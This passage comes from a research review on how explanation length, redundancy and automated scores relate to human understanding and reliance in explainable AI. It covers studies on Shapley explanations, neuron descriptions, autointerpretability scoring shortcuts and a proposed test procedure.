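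The study measured satisfaction, so it cannot show whether repetition makes an explanation harder to use. Researchers in education have tested this directly. Much of their work draws on *cognitive load theory*, which John Sweller developed in the 1980s. People can process only a small amount of new information at a time, so under this theory teaching materials should not waste that capacity.

In 1991, Chandler and Sweller taught students how blood flows through the heart. Some students had a diagram that was clear by itself, and others had the diagram with text describing the same flow. Those with only the diagram learned more, which researchers call the *redundancy effect*. Students cannot tell that the text repeats the diagram until they have read it and compared the two, which takes effort they could have used for learning.

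Whether a shorter explanation helps depends on the learner's experience. In a 1998 study of trainees learning about electrical circuits, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller found that beginners needed explanatory text in a diagram. As the trainees became more experienced, they did better with the diagram alone. Psychologists later named this pattern the *expertise reversal effect*. A first-time borrower might similarly benefit from the sentence "We consider income when we decide on loans", while for a mortgage broker it would be unnecessary reading.

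This evidence is compatible with the Harvard finding that repeated terms had little effect, because the Harvard experiments tested repeated words rather than redundant content. In those rule sets, a term could appear in several rules, and deleting one occurrence would have changed what that rule meant. The heart text could be removed without losing information.

Expertise does not always make people want shorter explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was employment, which the researchers expected them to know about, but preferred smaller ones when the subject was contact lenses. In a 1993 study by Kononenko, doctors rejected some rules because they were too short. These people wanted more of the factors behind a decision,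 whereas the experienced trainees no longer needed the help given with a diagram. An explanation for experts may therefore need more causes and less guidance.

### Longer explanations and confidence

An explanation can also affect whether people rely on an AI system when they should not. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of systems that advise doctors. In that study, very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none at all, prevented this but reduced trust.

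More recent work has found a similar problem with language models. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations and studied how people judge whether a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions are correct. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. According to a summary by iblai (2025), longer explanations made people more confident without improving accuracy, which iblai takes as a sign that people processed the explanations only superficially.

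The researchers' university describes two measures from the study (UC Irvine, 2025). The *calibration gap* is the difference between what a model can answer correctly and what people think it can. The *discrimination gap* concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The two can change separately. For example, a warning that lowered people's confidence in every answer equally could reduce the calibration gap without helping them find the mistakes.

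Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and a user checks any answer she is less than 80% confident in. If short explanations leave her 75% confident in every answer, she checks them all and can catch the 30 mistakes. If longer explanations raise her confidence to 85%, she checks none and accepts all 30 mistakes. The longer explanations make her worse at using the same answers, though she would probably still rate them as more convincing.

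Shortening the explanations would not necessarily solve the problem, because the user in this example is still too confident at 75% and still can't tell which answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues also reworded explanations to match the model's internal confidence, adding expressions of doubt when that confidence was low. This reduced both gaps. A few words of doubt make an explanation longer, but they can help the user see which answers to check.

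## Testing automated measures of explanation quality against people

Researchers cannot test every explanation on people, so they will continue to use automated scores, such as size, instead. To know whether a score is a good substitute, they need human validation, which tests whether the score agrees with measurements taken from people.

### The argument for human validation

The argument has three premises:

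1. A proxy must track its target in the setting where researchers use it.
2. It must still track the target after someone has optimised it.
3. The target must be the human measure that matters for the explanation's purpose.

Each premise concerns how people respond to explanations, so a formal definition of the proxy cannot show that it meets them.

To see why the setting matters, suppose two methods explain the same lending model. One is faithful and gives 2, 4 or 6 reasons, while the other is less faithful and pads its explanations to 8, 10 or 12. People use each explanation to predict the model's decisions.

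| Faithfulness (invented data) | Number of reasons | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 80% |
| High | 4 | 84% |
| High | 6 | 80% |
| Low | 8 | 60% |
| Low | 10 | 64% |
| Low | 12 | 60% |

The correlation between size and accuracy is −0.86 across all six explanations, but zero among the three faithful explanations and zero among the other three. Size predicts accuracy here only because it indicates which method produced the explanation. A researcher could use it to choose between the methods, but not to decide how many reasons the faithful method should give. Anyone who picked the smallest explanation would miss the better one, which gives four reasons.

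A proxy that was reliable when researchers validated it can become unreliable when an algorithm optimises for it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. An algorithm that generates many candidate explanations and keeps the one with the best score will favour good explanations, but also those whose scores are too high. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, error then accounts for half of the difference between the chosen explanation's score and a typical candidate's.

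The winner is still better than a typical candidate, so this effect alone does not make a proxy useless. Optimisation can do more damage when it produces kinds of explanation that nobody tested. In the example, an algorithm rewarded for giving fewer reasons would soon give fewer than two, and there are no data on explanations that short. Similarly, training sparse autoencoders for sparsity can cause feature absorption, in which the sparsity score improves while the features get worse.

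Human measures of explanation quality can disagree with one another. An automated measure that predicts people's satisfaction may not predict their accuracy, so a researcher who validates it only on satisfaction has no basis for claiming that it helps people make decisions.

### An audit of Shapley explanations

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested several common automated measures of explanation quality against people reviewing risky cases. All the explanations used Shapley values, which are calculated by adding features one at a time, with a stand-in value for each feature not yet added. The study compared eight variants that choose this value differently.

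The researchers applied the variants to two types of predictive model and five datasets covering maternal health, income, two kinds of credit, and card fraud. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw the model's risk score and usually an explanation made up of a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and called the explanation clear or confusing.

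The table gives the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, 1 means no difference from the average explanation.

| Stand-in for a missing feature | Average sparsity rank (1 = sparsest) | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from cases with a chosen range of scores | 2.15 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Zero | 3.97 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
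| The average value | 4.39 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values taken together from another case | 4.40 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each value drawn separately from the data | 4.98 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values that would change the decision | 5.17 | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 5.25 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values from similar cases | 5.68 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy. All eight estimates for confidence were above 1, though some were too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. According to the paper, three variants raised confidence substantially: those using the average value, values from similar cases and values that would change the decision.

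Two of these three variants, which raised confidence most, were also the ones the researchers approximated least accurately. To produce explanations quickly, they trained a neural network to estimate each variant's Shapley values. For the variants using similar cases and decision-changing values, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation for the same variant only 63% and 53% of the time on average, compared with 80% to 90% for the others.

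The paper warns that explanations may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason for concern, but it does not show that people accepted more of the model's mistakes. The accuracy results also do not rule out real effects. For the variant with the highest estimate, 1.19, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, that interval would include accuracies from 66% to 80% with one.

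The researchers then examined whether automated scores predicted clarity and confidence, after adjusting for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. The scores included measures of faithfulness, sparsity and stability under small changes to the input. None was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparsity was negatively associated with confidence.

The meaning of the sparsity result depends on how the researchers coded sparsity. They measured it with the L1/L2 ratio, which is lower for sparser explanations. If they used the raw ratio, a negative association would mean that people were more confident with sparser explanations. The researchers conclude the opposite, which is correct only if they reversed the ratio first, and they do not report whether they did.

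The averages in the table weakly support the paper's interpretation. The correlation between sparsity rank and confidence is 0.18, so people were slightly more confident with the denser variants, but with eight variants, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The correlation for clarity is 0.58, and people found the two sparsest variants the most confusing, but eight averages are too few to establish that relationship either.

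Every chart in the audit showed four features, whether the remaining features had almost no weight or a great deal, so the amount people had to read did not vary. The result is therefore about how the weight was distributed, and a lender could not use it to choose between a letter with two reasons and one with four.

### Neuron descriptions on which people and a score agree

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study of image classifiers, is more favourable to automated scores. It evaluates short descriptions of individual neurons, such as "lizard". A good description should apply to the images that activate the neuron and not to others. The researchers measured this by correlating the neuron's activation with the presence of the described concept.

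The automated version of the score uses SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, to judge whether the concept is present. In the human version, online workers saw a description with 15 images at a time and selected those that contained the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two classifiers, which made 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions, at a total cost of $720.

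| Method | ResNet-50, automated | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B-16, automated | ViT-B-16, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| MAIA | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

For ViT-B-16, people and SigLIP ranked the methods in the same order. For ResNet-50, the best and worst methods were the same in both rankings, but Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth place to second. The differences among the middle methods were small enough to be due to chance. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the order remained stable and that SigLIP is reliable for evaluating descriptions.

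SigLIP also helped produce the winning descriptions, because Linear Explanations learned them from SigLIP's outputs for the images. The automated score might therefore have favoured the method unfairly. People also ranked it first, so its success was not just an artefact of the score. But its lead over CLIP-Dissect was smaller with people than with the automated score, at 19% instead of 27% on ResNet-50 and 23% instead of 61% on ViT-B-16. The smaller lead is consistent with optimisation having inflated the automated score somewhat, but the human figures are too imprecise to rule out chance.

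The human ratings were not completely independent of SigLIP either, because the researchers used it to help choose which images the workers saw. They corrected for this statistically. They also reported a second version of the human results that combined the workers' answers with SigLIP's predictions, but the figures in the table come from the version that didn't combine them.

Human and automated scores agreed in this study but not in the Shapley audit. These results are compatible because people did different tasks in the two studies. In this one, workers labeled images, and the researchers put those labels into the same formula they used with SigLIP, so the human and automated scores measured the same quantity. In the Shapley audit, the automated scores described an attribution or the model's response to changed inputs, while the human measures recorded what people decided and how they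 felt about it.

Another difference is that Oikarinen and colleagues averaged over 100 neurons before ranking the methods, which removes much of the random variation. The audit tried to predict responses to individual explanations, where a single confusing case or hesitant participant has more influence.

The neuron study is therefore good evidence that SigLIP can replace people in labelling images. It does not show that a high-scoring description helps anyone understand a neuron, because the workers never had to use a description to predict or explain what the network did.

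The human evaluation also didn't test size, because every description shown to people had one concept. In the automated results, some methods scored higher when they could combine concepts. INVERT's score rose from 0.19 to 0.23 on ResNet-50, for example, but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on ViT-B-16. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a more complex description is usually more accurate but harder to understand. Their human evaluation could have measured the difference in accuracy, but not how hard the descriptions were to understand.

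### Scores that are high without an explanation

An automated scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the explanation it is supposed to judge. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found such shortcuts in the data that researchers use to score descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

In a common test called fuzzing, a language model is given a description of a feature and a passage with some words or word fragments marked, and is asked whether the marked parts fit the description. Chen studied 500 features of GPT-2 whose test results are stored on Neuronpedia, a public website. The passages that activated a feature were 17 fragments long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. A rule could therefore give the answer "yes" whenever the middle fragment was marked, without using the description or even the text of the passage.

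That rule achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models that had read the descriptions achieved 0.838. Another rule, which only counted the marks, achieved 0.969, because passages that did not activate the feature had more marks.

The website did not keep the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. Their exact positions in the non-activating passages are uncertain. If those positions were random, the middle-fragment rule would score 0.880, and its advantage over the language models would no longer be statistically significant. The rule that counts marks does not depend on these positions.

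The language models may not have used the shortcut in the data. The middle-fragment rule gave the wrong answer on only 16 passages per model, and the models rarely followed it on those. Chen also tested whether the shortcut changed the ranking of features. A commercial model called Jev predicted where 49 features would activate, first in the stored passages and then in ordinary web text cut at random places. Its average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The published scores may therefore be too high but still put the features in the right order.

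The shortcut did more harm when Chen trained a scorer on the stored passages. The scorer reached 0.526 on features it had not seen, but an identical one trained without descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of that score. Training rewarded whatever predicted the right answer, and the way the passages were constructed predicted most of it. When Chen tested the scorer trained with descriptions on ordinary text, its score fell by 63%. This is direct evidence for the premise about optimisation, although Chen optimised the scorer, not the explanations.

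Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without the explanation. Another check is to shuffle the explanations among the features. When Chen did this on ordinary text, Jev's score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, so Jev must have been using the content of the explanations. The random words in the LimitedInk experiment were a similar check on human readers.

### Experts' explanations as the target

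Another way to validate an automated system is to compare its explanations with those that experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built a system, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, that designs experiments to work out what each part of a circuit does. Its conclusions were fairly competitive with published analyses of six circuits, but the researchers also found several problems with the comparison itself.

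Experts can be wrong or incomplete. A published analysis of one small model described an attention head as attending to the previous word or fragment. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 new texts, the previous fragment received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A system that reported this behavior accurately could score lower because its answer differed from the experts' description.

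The system may also have memorized the answer. When asked, Claude could list the components of the well-known circuit for indirect object identification and describe their roles without running any experiments. Haklay and colleagues tested how much this mattered by mixing random noise into the experimental results. Performance fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory could not explain all of the system's success. At lower noise levels, however, the researchers could not tell whether the system was recalling the answer or still finding a pattern in the data.

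Comparing conclusions also does not measure the quality of the research that led to them. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one step did about as well as the one that designed its own experiments and revised its hypotheses.

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should have little effect on the model's output. A system that sorts heads by function should therefore put interchangeable heads in the same group. Across five tasks, groupings from the published analyses scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18.

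In four of the tasks, groupings that scored better on the new measure also tended to agree more closely with the experts. In the fifth, there was almost no relationship. The reliability of the expert analyses is in question, but an analysis can contain errors and still be far better than a random grouping, so agreement with it is useful evidence for the measure. The measure does not show whether a person would find the resulting explanations useful.

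### Human tests that measure the wrong thing

Using human participants does not guarantee that a test measures what matters. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared a simplified task with a more realistic one. Both tasks used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI system that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The system was right 75% of the time.

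Participants saw two types of explanation. One showed four similar meals whose fat content the system had on record, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people predicted what the system would decide. In the realistic task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both the system's recommendation and its explanations.

| Result | Example meals | List of ingredients |
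|---|---|---|
| Preferred in the simplified task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred in the realistic task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct in the realistic task when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct in the realistic task when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the example meals in the simplified task and the ingredient lists in the realistic one. In the realistic task, though, the example meals made them better at catching the system's mistakes. A researcher who ran only the simplified task would have made the better choice, but only because of a preference that did not hold in the realistic task. A researcher who asked users of the realistic system which explanations they liked would have chosen the ingredient lists.

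Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the simplified task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decision can ignore it. A follow-up with 11 people is consistent with this idea. They did the realistic task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the example meals, as most people had in the simplified task. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations more closely.

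The experiment concerned two styles of explanation, so it does not show that shorter or longer ones are better. But it limits what researchers can infer from Lage and colleagues' experiments on rule sets, in which participants had to read the rules to work out what the rules recommended. A loan officer with a queue of applications might skip a long explanation altogether, and those experiments could not detect that effect of length.

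A study's rating scale can also assume that redundancy makes an explanation worse. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) developed a method for explaining why a language model is unsure about a claim. Twelve people ranked 120 explanations on five criteria. One was non-redundancy, meaning that an explanation did not offer "irrelevant or repetitive information". Explanations from the new method ranked first on this criterion 76% of the time, and those from a simpler method 25% of the time.

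This shows which explanations people considered less redundant, but not whether they benefited from the difference, because the scale already counted non-redundancy as a merit. The criterion also combined irrelevance with repetition, and the two may affect readers differently. The researchers told participants to consider all the other criteria when they ranked overall quality, so an association between low redundancy and high quality would partly reflect the instructions.

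Agreement among the raters was moderate to low. The version of the method that scored highest on the automated measure of faithfulness ranked slightly lower for overall quality than a less faithful version. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the more faithful version stuck more closely to the extracted evidence, which was sometimes fragmentary and made the text less natural.

### Cost, noise and the attraction of length

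One objection to human validation is that people are expensive and unreliable judges, so checking a precise score against their answers may make evaluation worse. Haklay and colleagues, for example, consider manual evaluation impractical for automated interpretability because systems can produce explanations much faster than people can assess them.

Cost is less of an obstacle if researchers validate the score instead of every explanation. They need enough human data to establish where the score works, and can then use it there until the setting or the method changes. Oikarinen and colleagues also show that careful design can make the data cheaper. They estimate that a simpler design would have cost $108,000. Most of their savings came from choosing the most informative images, and the rest came from combining answers in a way that allowed for mistakes. However, their workers only had to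 recognise objects in images, at $0.004 per image. Loan officers or doctors would cost far more, and each answer would also cost more if the task took minutes.

Human judgements can be seriously noisy even when the task is easy. Oikarinen and colleagues' workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 images contained a lizard, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them but wrongly mark about 129 of the other 990, so only 6% of the marked images would contain a lizard. Repeated judgements can remove much of this noise. If three workers made mistakes independently, 75% of the images that all three marked would contain a lizard.

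Noise in human ratings also limits how well an automated measure can appear to perform. If two sets of human ratings of the same explanations have a correlation of only 0.49, even a perfect measure of what they have in common would be expected to correlate at about 0.7 with either set. Researchers should therefore report how well people agree with one another before concluding that a measure is poor because it doesn't match their ratings.

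Averaging more ratings does not remove a bias that raters share, such as a preference for length. People often rate longer explanations more highly, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length can raise confidence without improving accuracy. An automated score that simply rewards length may therefore pass validation against such ratings, so ratings should not be the only target. Researchers can also measure whether people make better decisions, and can compare a useful addition with padding of the same length. Automated scores can have systematic errors too, as Chen's shortcuts show, and measuring human performance is one way to find them.

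### A test procedure for size

A test of explanation size should separate the number of words from the information they contain. For example, each version of the refusal letter could start with "Your income is low" and add ten words of a different kind.

| Kind of addition | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Repetition | "The amount that you earn is below what we require." |
| Further sufficient cause | "You also have high debt and a missed loan payment." |
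| Detail the reader could infer | "We look at income when we decide whether to lend." |
| Irrelevant material | "You have had an account with us for two years." |

Differences among these four letters cannot come from word count, which is the same in all of them. To measure the effect of length, the researcher would write a second set with twenty added words of each kind instead of ten. Comparing the two versions of one kind would show whether more of it helps or harms. Adding twenty words of further causes would require a lender with a longer list of reasons for refusal.

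The procedure has five steps:

1. *Hold faithfulness fixed.* Use a model whose decision rule is known, and include only statements that are true. Choose a measure of faithfulness in advance and check that every version scores the same on it.
2. *Vary length and the kind of redundancy separately.* Assign people at random to the short letter or to one of the eight longer versions.
3. *Add controls.* Give one group no explanation, and another group explanations that belong to different cases. If the second group does as well as the others, people are not using the content.
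4. *Measure performance in a realistic task.* Let people ignore the explanation if they wish, and make the system wrong in some cases. Record accuracy, time and confidence, with separate figures for the cases in which the system is wrong.
5. *Retest after optimisation.* Have an algorithm search for explanations with the best size score at the same level of faithfulness, and test them with new people and new cases.

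Faithfulness is hard to hold fixed across the letters. All of them have perfect sufficiency, but the letter with further causes has better comprehensiveness than the rest because it covers both routes to a refusal. If it produced better decisions, the reason might be its fuller account of the rule rather than its length, so the researcher should analyse that letter separately.

The task given to participants also needs to match the reader's question. Adding the same detail to an explanation could slow down an officer who is checking a refusal but save an applicant from a second refusal, so the researcher should test both tasks and not average the results.

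Such a study would need about 1,250 independent decisions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%. With nine letters and two control groups, that makes 13,750 decisions. Buçinca and colleagues paid people $5 for 24 decisions in their realistic task, and at that rate the study would cost about $2,900. The true cost would be higher, because decisions by the same person are not fully independent.

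The researcher should also decide beforehand what would count as success. If shorter letters save time without changing accuracy, size is a proxy for reading time. If they raise confidence but not accuracy, the added confidence is no reason to prefer them. The researcher can use size as a proxy for task performance only if shorter letters lead to better decisions at the same level of faithfulness and the advantage persists in the retest. If optimisation improves the size score but not accuracy, size is no longer a suitable target for that algorithm, however strong the original correlation was.
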